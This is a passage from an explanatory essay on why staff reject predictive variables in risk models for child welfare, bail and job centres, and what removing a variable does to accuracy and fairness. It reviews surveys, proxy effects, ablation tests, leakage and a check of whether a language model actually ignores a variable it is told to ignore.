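In each case the worker considered how the variable might lead to harm. A father's convictions may well predict danger across thousands of families, but a screener who knows he never sees the child has good reason to think they don't predict it for this child.

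Staff may not know how much to subtract. In the invented job centre's formula, missed appointments account for 13 of the 38 percentage points in the woman's score. A caseworker who sees only "38%" might guess 2 points or 30. The Allegheny staff also saw only a number, or a message that the case had to be investigated or could be dropped. The county published technical documents about the tool online but deliberately told its staff little because it feared they would manipulate the data.

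So screeners experimented by betting informally on the next score, and some ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see how the score changed. They were right about much of it, including the effect of earlier reports, but many believed that reports with more people always scored higher. Additional parents and alleged perpetrators did raise the score, but additional children lowered it. A screener who adjusted a score downward because the family had many children would have been correcting it in the wrong direction.

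Some workers also thought that claiming welfare raised a family's score, although the tool had stopped using welfare records in November 2018. They may still have been partly right, since other records can act as proxies for poverty. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (GroupLens, 2022) describes related research at the same office. The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was 7 percentage points under the workers' decisions and would have been 18 under the tool alone. Most of the workers interviewed said they were looking at each family's circumstances and hadn't set out to reduce the gap.

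The county's log records little of this reasoning. If a score is 18 or higher, the case normally has to be investigated, and a supervisor who decides otherwise must write an explanation. For lower scores, staff can discount a variable without explaining why. Even the required explanations may reveal little, because staff found them tedious to write and some said the replies were dismissive. Staff also knew that an analytics team monitored how often they overrode high scores. Some admitted to going along with a score against their own judgement, so the log may not show every disagreement.

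The investigators and caseworkers who handle the case next know even less. The county's Department of Human Services explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that they never see the score, which keeps it from influencing their view of the family. But hiding the score also made things awkward for a supervisor in the study by Kawakami and colleagues, because caseworkers complained about investigations the supervisor had approved only because of the score.

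Staff directly controlled one variable, the type of allegation. One worker, who thought it affected the score, avoided going "super crazy on allegations" when entering them, so as not to raise the score unfairly. The worker had gone from discounting a variable to altering its value. A screener suggested a more open way to do this, a function for removing an item and seeing the new score. If the software saved those attempts, the county would have a record of which variables its staff distrusted.

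### Telling a language model to ignore something

A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that responds to written instructions, seems to offer such a function to anyone who can type. *Digital Welfare & the Limits of Human Oversight* (Tuite, 2026) describes public employment services as increasingly moving towards these models. Without an analyst's help, a team leader at the job centre could give one a client's file and write: "Rate this person's chances of finding work. Ignore missed appointments." The Danish and American fieldwork did not cover such tools, so it doesn't show whether staff would write these instructions or how they would check them.

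When an analyst deletes missed appointments from a logistic regression, that term can no longer affect the sum. The team leader's instruction only adds a sentence to the text. The missed appointments are still in the file, and the language model calculates its answer from all of the text together, so the instruction may reduce their influence a great deal or hardly at all. Removing the entries from the file beforehand is more reliable, but a caseworker's note about a "talk about reliability" would still be a good proxy for them.

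The centre could test whether the model follows the instruction to ignore missed appointments. An analyst would make two copies of each of 200 old files, identical except that one shows no missed appointments and the other shows four. She would submit both with the instruction and compare the ratings. Because a language model can give different answers to the same text, she should also submit some identical copies to see how much the ratings vary by chance. If the ratings of the altered copies differ by clearly more than that, the model is still using missed appointments. The test wouldn't detect the influence of proxies, such as the note about reliability, because they would be the same in both copies.

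If the software saves what staff type, the log will contain the team leader's exact words, a much fuller record than the Danish caseworkers left. But it will record only what she asked for. An auditor who reads it may conclude that missed appointments played no part in the ratings, and can't check whether that is true without the test.

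## Why do staff reject variables that predict well?

The Danish caseworkers kept words like "heavy" out of their clients' files even though they knew a prediction tool would do worse without those words. Staff reject variables that predict well for two kinds of reason. Some variables clash with norms, meaning people's views on what an organisation may properly count for or against someone. Others fit badly with the work staff have to do. The table defines four objections of each kind, with examples from the invented job centre.

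| Objection | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Norms: discrimination | The variable makes the model treat people worse because they belong to a protected group, or leaves such a group worse off | Postcode, if most people in the high-unemployment districts are immigrants |
| Norms: privacy | The organisation has no right to know the fact, or the client disclosed it for another purpose | A diagnosis that a client mentioned to explain an absence |
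| Norms: lack of control | The client did not choose the fact and can't change it | Age |
| Norms: irrelevance | The fact has no proper bearing on this decision, even if it predicts the outcome | School grades from thirty years ago |
| Work: lateness | Staff must decide before they know the value | A medical assessment that takes three months |
| Work: no possible action | Nobody at the organisation can do anything about the fact | The closure of the town's only factory |
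| Work: no explanation | A caseworker can't tell the client in ordinary words what the variable is or why it counts | The logarithm of the days since the last job |
| Work: wrong cause | The variable's effect contradicts what staff believe causes the outcome | A blank education field that lowers a client's score |

Staff can object to one variable for several reasons. A caseworker might object to age because people don't choose it and because coaching can't change it. The second objection is weak if the model is used only to decide who gets help, since a variable that nobody can change may still indicate who needs that help most.

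New data can settle only some of these disputes. A caseworker who doubts that a blank education field is linked to lower risk might change her mind if the pattern held in next year's records. A colleague who thinks old school grades have no place in the decision never doubted that they predict, so more evidence that they do would not change his mind.

Rejecting a variable because it arrives late is only sometimes a variable override. An analyst who fits a model to old files may find that medical assessments predict very well, because they had been added by the time the analyst used the files. If the assessments never arrive in time for new clients, dropping them isn't an override, since an analyst who cared only about accurate predictions for those clients would drop them too. It is an override if the assessments would arrive within a week and the manager refuses to wait.

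### What people think it is fair to use

Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues surveyed 576 Americans in autumn 2017 for *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018). They told respondents that judges in Broward County, Florida, had started using a computer program to help decide which defendants to release on bail. They asked whether it was fair for the program to use each of ten kinds of information, all taken from the questionnaire for COMPAS, a commercial tool that some American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending.

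Of the respondents, 196 were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and 380 belonged to a panel that roughly matched the American population. The percentages below are for the Mechanical Turk workers, who were more educated and more liberal than the country. Their answers not included in these percentages were neutral.

| Information about the defendant | Fair to use | Unfair to use |
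|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of job and housing | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Safety of the neighbourhood | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

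The panel ranked the ten variables similarly, but its members agreed less with one another. None of the ten variables is race or gender, yet most of the 196 people thought half of the variables were unfair to use.

To find out why, the researchers also asked respondents to rate each variable on eight properties, using a seven-point scale. Relevance mattered most. Each extra point multiplied the odds that a respondent would call the variable fair by 2.47, which would raise a 50% chance to about 71%. Respondents were also more likely to call a variable fair if they thought that it caused the outcome, that it could be assessed reliably, or that the defendant could choose to change it. They were less likely to call it fair if they considered it private or thought that using it would trap people in a vicious cycle.

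The remaining two properties, both about discrimination, were whether using the variable would harm protected groups and whether belonging to such a group could cause the variable. Neither had a statistically significant effect, perhaps partly because the list left out race and gender. The figure for relevance also needs some caution, because a respondent who has already decided that a variable is unfair may call it irrelevant for that reason.

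A simple statistical model could use the eight ratings alone to predict whether a respondent would call a variable fair, with about 88% accuracy. People who agreed about a variable's properties therefore mostly agreed about its fairness. Respondents disagreed more about the properties themselves, particularly about causal questions, such as whether living in a dangerous neighbourhood makes someone more likely to break bail. If staff are similar, a manager and a lawyer who argue over whether a variable is fair may be arguing about a factual question that neither has checked.

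The 2021 review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* found six studies on which variables people consider fair to use. In the research it covers, respondents thought it less fair to use race and political affiliation than age and health. People's lack of control over a variable can't explain that ranking, because they choose their politics but not their age.

### Do people still object when leaving out race or gender does harm?

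In *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, Nyarko, Goel and Sommers (2021) tested how firmly people oppose the use of race and gender. In July 2020 they asked 1,009 American adults to choose between two tools for estimating how dangerous a defendant would be if released before trial. Half of the respondents chose between a tool that used the defendant's race and one that ignored it. The other half answered the same question about gender.

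Among people given no further information, 90% preferred the tool that ignored race, and 65% preferred the one that ignored gender. This group had only 126 people, so each percentage is based on about 60 of them.

Another group first read a short summary of an argument by experts. In the version about race, the experts argued that police often arrest black men for minor violations but let white men go, so three earlier arrests are weaker evidence that a black man is dangerous than that a white man is. A tool that ignored race would therefore overestimate black defendants' risk. In the version about gender, they argued that women were less likely than men to commit violent crimes, so a tool that ignored gender would overestimate women's risk. After reading, the group's average answer was close to 0 on a scale from −3 (strongly prefer the tool that ignores race or gender) to 3 (strongly prefer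 the tool that uses it).

The researchers also gave some respondents invented results. In these, the blind tool always released half of each group, while the tool that used race released between 30% and 70% of black defendants, depending on the version. Support for the tool that used race rose with the share of black defendants it released. When it released fewer than the blind tool, respondents answered much like those who had received no information, as if people had assumed that outcome from the start.

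Nyarko and colleagues conclude that many people want to leave out race because they expect this to protect black defendants, not because they think using it is always wrong. The invented results support that reading. But the summary of the experts' argument had a larger effect than any of them, and it also implied that using race would make the predictions more accurate. Many of the readers who then chose the tool with race gave accuracy as their reason, and hardly any mentioned release rates. An earlier survey of 100 people, which the researchers cite, suggests that accuracy matters by itself. The share who thought it fair to use race rose from 21% to 42% when respondents were told that race made the predictions more accurate, and for gender it rose from 26% to 55%.

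Most people in these surveys will never choose a model's variables at work. Nyarko and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 209 people who had or were studying for a computer science degree, and with 249 practising American lawyers. The experts' argument shifted both groups by about as much as it had shifted the public. This is some evidence that lawyers don't hold a stricter view of their own, but the lawyers surveyed didn't have to defend their answers in court, as a company lawyer who approves the use of race might.

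### When a variable makes no sense to the people using it

Studies of objections that arise from the work itself more often involve working professionals. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors who screened child abuse reports in a Colorado county. The county was introducing a model that used 461 variables to estimate how likely a child was to be removed from home within two years. The researchers built a display, also called Sibyl, that showed how much each variable had raised or lowered the score. Thirteen of the screeners tried it on real descriptions of old cases, combined with artificial data for the variables.

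One screener noticed that two parents' missing dates of birth had lowered a child's predicted risk, and wrote that they "can't imagine" this "is protective". A possible explanation is that the county knows least about families it has never dealt with. A missing date would then suggest a short history with the authorities, which could predict a lower risk. The screener would be right that missing dates don't make a child safer, but wrong to doubt that they help predict risk.

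When screeners thought the model was wrong about a case, they tended to disregard its score altogether rather than correct for the odd variable. A variable that looks absurd could therefore do more harm than its weight suggests, although the researchers did not measure whether the screeners' decisions got better or worse. The most common reason screeners gave for trusting the model was that its score matched their own intuition. Staff would probably be happier with a model that used only variables they already believe in, but they would learn less from it.

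In a later paper, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, drew on this project and four others to describe what different people need from a variable. They distinguish five types of user: developers, theorists, ethicists, decision makers, and the people a model affects. Developers mainly want variables that predict well and are in a format the software can process. Decision makers such as the screeners usually need some of the following properties:

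- A readable variable has a name in familiar words and not a code such as "x12".
- A human-worded variable is phrased as its users would phrase it. Screeners preferred "the child has no siblings" to "the child has siblings: false".
- An understandable variable refers to something real that users can reason about, such as age but not the logarithm of humidity.
- A meaningful variable is one that users have reason to believe is related to the outcome. The missing dates of birth failed here.

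Some users also want a variable they can trace to the original data, or one simple enough to recalculate themselves. These wishes can conflict. *Building explainability into the components of machine-learning models* (Zewe, 2022) describes hospital clinicians who wanted to see the original heart readings behind a summary figure. A group of learning scientists instead preferred a single variable called "participation" to separate counts of things like forum posts.

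An analyst can often reword a variable without removing it from the model. If a caseworker complains about "the logarithm of the days since the last job", the display can show the number of days and leave the calculation unchanged. Rewording won't satisfy someone who doesn't believe the variable is related to the outcome, but removing it may have little effect on the model's performance. Zytek told Zewe that the child welfare model performed almost as well with only interpretable variables, though she gave no figures.

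Zytek and colleagues also warn that a developer could hide race inside a broad variable called "socioeconomic factors", which staff might find understandable. Their other warning is that a model restricted to variables people already find meaningful can't reveal unexpected patterns.

### How to recognise self-interest

Staff may also reject a variable because leaving it out benefits them. A lawyer who rules out gender, as the lawyers at Digix did, reduces the risk of a lawsuit that she would have to defend. Caseworkers who keep their own judgements out of a model make it harder for the model to replace them. People seldom give such reasons in a meeting, and may not be aware of them. The reason they do give usually supports the same decision, so the best evidence comes from cases where self-interest and the stated reason would lead to different decisions.

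Suppose the job centre's lawyer objects that using postcode discriminates against immigrants, and the regulator then confirms in writing that the centre may use it. If she drops her objection even though the effect on immigrants hasn't changed, she was probably worried about the legal risk. But she might instead trust the regulator's view of what counts as discrimination. To separate these explanations, researchers could promise some lawyers that their employer's insurer would pay any claim, and give others an official opinion that using postcode is fair. The insurer's promise gives a lawyer a reason to drop her objection only if she was worried about the legal risk.

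Whether staff object consistently is another clue to their reasons. If buses are bad in immigrant districts, a model that uses missed appointments may harm immigrants as much as one that uses postcode. A lawyer who cares about that harm should object to both variables, even if nobody has ever sued over missed appointments.

It is harder to tell whether caseworkers object to a variable to protect their influence over decisions. The centre could ask them about the same variable in two versions of the tool, one that advises them and one that allocates coaching places automatically. If they object only to the automatic version, they may be defending their role, but they may also reasonably fear that nobody would notice when the variable led to a wrong prediction. A self-interested objection can still be right. Discrimination law, for example, relies partly on employers' fear of being sued to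 stop them from discriminating.

### From "unfair" to "the model must not use it"

People who call a variable unfair often go straight on to conclude that the model must not use it. That conclusion depends on several further claims. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Using this variable in this decision is unfair to some people.
2. Removing it would end the unfairness, or most of it.
3. Removing it would not cause another unfairness that is as bad or worse.
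4. No other remedy would work as well at a lower cost.
5. An organisation should remove a variable whenever all of this is true.
6. So the model must not use it.

Someone who thinks it is always wrong to judge people by their race doesn't need most of these steps. If using the variable is itself unfair, removing it ends that unfairness by definition. But anyone who objects to the variable because of its effects on people has to check whether the claims about removing it are true.

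Removing a sensitive variable may not make a model fairer if a proxy for it remains. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) tested a hiring algorithm with and without applicants' race, gender and ethnicity, but kept variables such as geography that may be correlated with them. The outcomes differed only slightly, so if the unblinded algorithm had been treating a group unfairly, removing these variables would have done little to help. The small difference doesn't prove that race had no influence, though, because it probably combines two effects. For instance, removing race changed how much an elite education counted for Asian applicants. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of the field, cites studies in which leaving out sensitive variables made models less accurate without making them less discriminatory.

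*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity* examines a compromise in which analysts use the sensitive variable to fit the model but leave it out of the finished version. Suppose the job centre wants a model that can't use gender to give men and women the same chance of coaching. The fitting program might achieve this by giving extra points for past part-time work, which more women have done. This would help a man who once worked part-time and disadvantage a woman who had always worked full-time. The paper finds that when other variables partly reveal who belongs to a group, such models still treat the groups differently and also discriminate between members of the same group.

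Removing a variable can also create unfairness. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives an example from diabetes screening. A model that ignored race put some Asian patients' risk at 1.15%, when nearly 2% of such patients had the disease. It put some white patients' risk at 1.9%, when the true figure was 1.3%. As a result, it recommended against screening Asian patients who could expect to benefit on balance, and recommended screening white patients who could not. Someone can still consider any use of race wrong, but has to accept that leaving it out here leads to worse care for a minority.

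In a laboratory experiment reported in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) found that giving people predictions based on gender-specific information could reduce the average gap between their decisions about men and women. A manager who removes gender from a model to prevent bias may therefore increase the influence of staff's own biases on decisions.

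Finally, removing a variable has to be better than the alternatives. *Keeping Designers in the Loop* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) used records of American defendants to build a range of models for predicting reoffending. Some made as few mistakes as possible, while others spread their mistakes more evenly between black and white defendants. For each model, the paper counted how many people in each group were wrongly marked as likely to reoffend and how many were wrongly cleared, and took the larger of the two differences between the groups as the racial gap. Reducing that gap from 158 people to 21 raised the total number of mistakes from 1,253 to 1,651. That is a large increase, and in some cases removing a variable might narrow the gap with fewer added mistakes.

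Banning a variable or limiting the gap between groups doesn't necessarily make a model less accurate. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, points out that an analyst can often find many models that are about equally accurate, and some of them may also meet a fairness requirement.

Staff have the strongest case for removing a variable when they object to using the fact itself, such as a diagnosis that a client disclosed in confidence. Deleting the diagnosis meets most of that objection, unless it can be inferred from other variables. If staff object that immigrants get too few coaching places, deleting postcode may change nothing or leave immigrants with even fewer. The centre would have to compare how many places immigrants get with and without postcode in the model.

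## How much accuracy is lost when a variable is removed?

Removing a variable from a model takes away only the information that the remaining variables don't carry. The model can therefore lose almost no accuracy without a variable that predicts the outcome well by itself, but lose a lot without one that looks useless by itself. A manager can't tell how much accuracy a veto will lose from how well the variable predicts by itself, and an analyst has to refit the model without the variable to find out.

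### The arithmetic with two variables

Suppose the centre wants to predict how many months each client will stay out of work, using only months since the last job and missed appointments. The analyst standardises all three quantities, which means rescaling each one so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation (a measure of how widely the values spread) is 1. The explained variance of the best linear model is then

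$$R^2 = \frac{r_1^2 + r_2^2 - 2\,r_1 r_2 r_{12}}{1 - r_{12}^2}$$

Here *r*₁ is the correlation between months since the last job and the outcome, *r*₂ is the correlation between missed appointments and the outcome, and *r*₁₂ is the correlation between the two variables. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship. If the model has one variable, R² is the square of that variable's correlation with the outcome.

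Let *r*₁ be 0.5 and *r*₂ be 0.4. The cost of removing missed appointments then depends on *r*₁₂:

| Correlation between the two variables | R² with both | R² without missed appointments | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.266 | 0.25 | 0.016 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Missed appointments predict equally well by themselves in every row, where they account for 16% of the variation. Removing them costs all of that if the two variables are unrelated, about a tenth of it if they correlate at 0.6, and nothing if they correlate at 0.8. Subtracting *r*₁² from the formula shows why:

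$$\text{loss} = \frac{(r_2 - r_1 r_{12})^2}{1 - r_{12}^2}$$

If missed appointments predicted the outcome only through their link with months since the last job, their correlation with the outcome would be *r*₁*r*₁₂. In the bottom row, that product is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which equals their actual correlation, so missed appointments add nothing to the prediction.

The formula also applies to variables that predict nothing by themselves. Suppose the number of appointments the centre offered each client has no correlation with months out of work, but has a correlation of 0.6 with missed appointments, since people with more appointments have more to miss. A model with missed appointments alone has an R² of 0.16. Adding the number of appointments offered raises it to 0.25, because missing two appointments out of three is a worse sign than missing two out of twenty. A manager who removed the number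 offered because it seemed obviously irrelevant would reduce the model's explained variance by more than a third.

### How a proxy takes over

When the two original variables correlate at 0.6, the full model gives months since the last job a weight of 0.41 and missed appointments a weight of 0.16. If the analyst removes missed appointments and refits the model, the weight on months since the last job rises to 0.50, because it now also captures some of the predictive information in missed appointments.

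Removing missed appointments from the model only partly stops it from counting them against people. The full model predicts that clients whose missed appointments are one standard deviation above average will stay out of work 0.40 standard deviations longer than the average client. After the removal and refit, this difference falls by only a quarter, to 0.30, because these clients also tend to have already been out of work for longer. Deleting the term without refitting would have reduced the difference to 0.24, so the refit restores some of what the manager meant to remove.

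Whether months since the last job should count as a proxy for missed appointments depends on the definition. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) gives a narrow one from the US Federal Reserve, under which a variable is a proxy for a protected attribute only if its whole association with the outcome runs through that attribute. A variable that still predicts the outcome among people who share the attribute is not a proxy, however closely the two are related. By that standard, months since the last job would not be a proxy, because it predicts unemployment even among clients with the same number of missed appointments. It still takes over some of the weight of missed appointments when that variable is removed.

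A variable may correlate only weakly with each of the others and still be easy to reconstruct from all of them together. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of a person's browsing history, which can reveal gender although no single page visit would. Removing such a variable would reduce accuracy only slightly and do little to remove its influence.

### Testing a removal

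An analyst can measure the loss with an ablation test, refitting the model without the variable and comparing the two versions on cases not used to fit either one. *Comparing Model-agnostic Feature Selection Methods through Relative Efficiency* (2025) describes the formal version, "leave-one-covariate-out", which removes one variable at a time and treats it as important if predictions get significantly worse without it. The test measures only the model's accuracy, and staff who can still see the removed information may take it into account anyway.

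A common shortcut can overstate the loss. The analyst keeps the finished model, shuffles one variable's values at random among the clients, and measures how much worse the predictions become. This is quicker than refitting the model, but it doesn't let the other variables make up for the lost information. In the example with a correlation of 0.6, shuffling missed appointments lowers R² by 0.049, about three times the 0.016 that the centre would lose by removing them and refitting. Charts of "variable importance" often come from shuffling, so a manager who is told that a variable is too important to drop should ask whether anyone has refitted the model without it.

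Testing variables one at a time can also understate how much accuracy is lost when they are removed. In *The C-index illusion*, Da Silva and Alvares (2026) reproduced a published model that uses sensor readings from hard drives to predict when the drives will fail. They scored it with the C-index, a measure related to the AUC that gives the chance that the model ranks two drives in the order they fail.

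The full model scored 0.9595. When Da Silva and Alvares removed a single reading, the score never fell by as much as 0.03. When they removed three readings together, all related to age and use, it fell to 0.8676, because the three had compensated for one another. Removing three readings that track physical wear made almost no difference, even together. They removed the groups from a "frozen" model, apparently without refitting it, so a refitted model might have recovered some of the loss.

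The pattern in the hard drive data should worry any organisation where staff veto variables one after another. A lawyer at the job centre might remove age in March, a manager might remove years of education in June, and a director might remove months since the last job in September. If the analyst tests each veto separately against the original model, all three may look harmless, so she needs to test them together.

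The result also depended on which drives were in the data. In an earlier version that included every healthy drive, removing the number of hours a drive had been switched on lowered the score by 0.28. That loss disappeared when da Silva and Alvares limited the healthy drives to those more than seven years old, as in the original model. The effect of removing a variable in one office may likewise not hold in another with different clients, even if both use the same variables.

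### How few variables are enough?

Studies of real decisions suggest that many variables can be removed with little loss of accuracy, provided the right ones stay. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared human judges with two kinds of linear model, one with weights fitted to the data and one that gave every standardised variable the same weight. The table shows how well each set of predictions correlated with the actual outcomes.

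| Outcome | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on fresh cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of 90 Illinois students (judges at Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades (judges at Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of 111 Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the judges in all four rows and the fitted weights in three. Dawes explains this with a "flat maximum", meaning that small changes to the best weights hardly change the predictions. If two variables are uncorrelated, a score that counts the first double still correlates at 0.80 with a score that counts the second double.

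This helps to explain why a model can lose little accuracy when a variable is removed and a correlated variable takes on its weight. But Dawes's equal-weight models kept every variable, and someone had to know whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. His results show that the exact weights matter less than people expect, not that variables are dispensable. He thinks people are much better at choosing variables than at combining them. He had in mind experts who choose variables because they predict the outcome, which is a different task from rejecting variables for reasons of privacy or fairness.

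*Simple Rules for Complex Decisions* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2017) tests small models more directly. It uses 165,000 criminal cases from a large American city, in which judges had to decide whether to release defendants before trial or set bail. The researchers estimated who would fail to appear in court with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, using 64 variables. They compared it with a points system that used only age and the number of earlier failures to appear. A 19-year-old with one earlier failure gets 14 points (8 for age and 6 for the failure), while a 40-year-old with two gets 10 (2 for age and 8 for the failures). A court that released everyone below 10.5 points would release the older defendant and set bail for the younger one.

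The two-variable system performed almost identically to the random forest. Jung and colleagues estimate that it would release 84% of defendants, compared with the judges' 69%, while the share who failed to appear would rise only from 13.3% to 13.6%. They had left race out of the random forest for legal and policy reasons, and report that including it did not significantly affect performance. The estimates rely partly on a model, since nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have come to court if released. The researchers tested how much hidden differences between defendants could change the results, and found the results fairly stable.

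They then tried similar rules on 22 public datasets with an average of 38 variables each. Rules with at most five variables had an average AUC of 87%, against 92% for a random forest with all of them. This means the rules put 13% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 8% for the random forest. Most of the gap seems to come from the random forest's ability to use variables in complicated combinations, and probably not from dropping variables, because logistic regression with all the variables did no better than the five-variable rules.

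Jung and colleagues also offer a formula for the loss. They treat the simple model's scores as the full model's scores plus random noise:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{simple}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}_{\text{full}})}{\sqrt{1+\gamma}}\right)$$

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the full model's scores among people with the same outcome. If γ is 0.25, an AUC of 0.90 falls to 0.87. Even if γ is 1, so that the noise varies as much as the scores, the AUC falls only to 0.82. The formula assumes bell-shaped scores and noise unrelated to the outcome. A veto that lowered the scores of everyone in the outlying districts would not be noise of this kind, and its effect on them might not show up in an average figure.

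For jobseekers, a few variables also seem to provide most of the useful information. In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) sorted the variables in German employment records into five groups. They added one group at a time, always choosing the one that helped most to find people at risk of long-term unemployment. Most of the gain came from past dealings with the employment agency, such as earlier unemployment and benefits. The other groups, including one with age, gender and nationality, added comparatively little.

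The group of variables entered first is credited with all the predictive power it shares with the others, so this result doesn't show how much accuracy would be lost by removing agency history. In the two-variable example with a correlation of 0.6, missed appointments add 0.16 if entered first but only 0.016 if entered second. If the agency banned its own history from the model, employment records might make up for much of the loss, but finding out would require refitting the model.

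### Equally accurate models that pick different people

Because variables overlap, an analyst can often build several models that are about equally accurate but rely on different variables. *The impact of modeling decisions in statistical profiling* (Bach, Kern and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with data on German jobseekers. The study gave 157 variables to four kinds of model, fitted them to spells of unemployment from 2010 to 2015, and tested them on 89,710 spells that began in 2016. The best three models had AUCs of 0.760, 0.763 and 0.770. These models were a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, a random forest, and gradient boosting, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the last.

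The researchers then had each model flag the 10% of spells with the highest risk, about 9,000, as an agency might do to allocate places on a support programme. The lists from the logistic regression and gradient boosting shared about 72% of their entries, so about 2,500 spells on each list were missing from the other. Age was the most important variable in both tree-based models, while the regression relied more on how long people had previously spent in work, on benefits or looking for a job.

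Suppose two variables each correlate at 0.5 with the outcome and at 0.8 with each other. A model using either one alone has an R² of 0.25, and using both raises it only to 0.28. But the predictions of the two single-variable models correlate at just 0.8, so they would rank many clients differently. Measures such as R² and AUC don't show this difference because they summarise the number and size of a model's errors, not which clients they affect.

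Age was important in the tree-based models, which seems to conflict with what Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues found, that the group of variables containing age added little. This may be partly because Bach and colleagues measured importance by shuffling a variable's values without retraining the model, so the model couldn't learn to use other variables instead. Older people have had more time to build up a history with the agency, so that history probably contains some of the same information as age.

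An organisation that vetoes a variable therefore may not have to choose between accuracy and its norms, as is often claimed. People who say that banning age will reduce accuracy have usually compared one model that uses age with one that doesn't, when they should have compared it with the best model anyone can build without age. As Fazelpour argued about fairness requirements, an acceptable model may already exist among those that are about equally accurate. If so, the organisation can follow its norms and lose almost no accuracy. But if the banned variable carries information that nothing else does, as in the top row of the first table, the organisation will lose accuracy and has to decide whether the norm is worth it.

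Calling the two models "about equally accurate" is a judgement. Of the spells that gradient boosting flagged, 37.2% lasted more than a year, compared with 35.1% for the logistic regression. On a list of 9,000, gradient boosting would correctly identify about 190 more people. An agency could reasonably accept missing them in exchange for a model its caseworkers can understand, but it should know that number as well as the 0.01 difference in AUC.

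Removing gender and nationality made even less difference: Bach and colleagues left both out of their main models and found only very modest improvements when they put them back. The choice of method had a more visible effect on who was flagged. When the models flagged the top 25% of spells, non-Germans made up 15% of the logistic regression's list but 12% of the lists from the random forest and gradient boosting, and the pattern was similar when the models could use nationality. Staff who debate whether to ban nationality but leave the choice of method to the analyst may be focusing on the less important decision.

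### When removing a variable helps

Removing a variable can make a model predict better in use, even when an ablation test on old records shows a loss of accuracy. The clearest case is leakage, where a variable contains information from after the prediction is made. *When Administrative Networks Fail* (2025) describes a model for predicting which engineering students would drop out. An early version had an AUC of 1.00, which made its developers suspicious. They found that one variable recorded whether a student was still enrolled after the period the model's data was supposed to cover. None of the students who were still enrolled had dropped out, compared with 89.3% of the rest. Another variable recorded whether the student had graduated. The developers removed both variables and rebuilt the model.

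The perfect score was worthless because nobody has those facts about a new student. Removing such a variable isn't a variable override, and neither is dropping a medical assessment that arrives too late. But the analyst has to notice the problem first, and most leaks are less obvious than a perfect score. At the job centre, a field called "referred to specialist team" might look like an excellent predictor of long-term unemployment until a caseworker mentions that clients are referred only after ten months. The analyst often doesn't know when a field is filled in, but the staff who fill it in usually do.

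A variable's meaning can also change after the analyst has fitted the model. Suppose months since the last job and missed appointments are uncorrelated and together give an R² of 0.41. The centre then moves its appointments to the telephone, and missing one is no longer related to finding work. If the old weights stay in place, R² falls to 0.09, because the model still adjusts its predictions for missed appointments. Without that variable, R² would be 0.25. The veto therefore lowers R² by 0.16 if the old pattern holds and raises it by 0.16 if the pattern breaks down completely. Refitting on new records would also solve the problem, but the centre has to wait a year to learn who became long-term unemployed.

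Bach and colleagues excluded all records from before 2010 because labour market reforms between 2002 and 2005 had fundamentally changed how Germany supported unemployed people. The relationships in the data seem to have been fairly stable over the years they used, since models fitted only to 2015 did slightly worse on 2016 than models fitted to all six years.

The hardest case is a variable that reflects how people were treated in the past. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) discusses models meant to help decide which pneumonia patients needed a hospital bed. In the records, patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients, so a model gave asthma patients a lower predicted risk. They died less often because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that relied on the model to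 send low-risk patients home would have denied asthma patients the extra treatment that had lowered their death rate.

Asthma did predict survival in those records, so removing it would make the model look less accurate when tested on them. Keeping it would cause harm only once the hospital began to act on the predictions. The same could happen at the job centre if caseworkers had always given extra coaching to clients with a disability. Those clients might find work faster than average, and staff who followed the model would then give their coaching places to someone else.

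Deleting the variable is only a partial remedy. A refitted model might shift the misleading weight to inhaler prescriptions, which are a good proxy for asthma. Even if no proxy remained, the model would treat asthmatic patients as having average risk when their risk is higher. A better approach is to predict what would happen without the special treatment. Jung and colleagues did something like this by fitting their bail model only to defendants whom judges had released without bail. That works if the other defendants are similar to those released, once the recorded variables are taken into account. It would be much harder for the pneumonia patients, because doctors had sent home so few of those with asthma.

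An analyst with only the records is unlikely to spot such a problem, because the pattern is real and holds up on new cases from the same hospital. A nurse who says asthma can't protect anyone from pneumonia is raising the same kind of objection as the Colorado screener did about the missing dates of birth. She would be right to stop the hospital from acting on the prediction, even though her veto would show up as a loss of accuracy in an ablation test.

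## Do staff use the model more, and decide better, when they control its variables?

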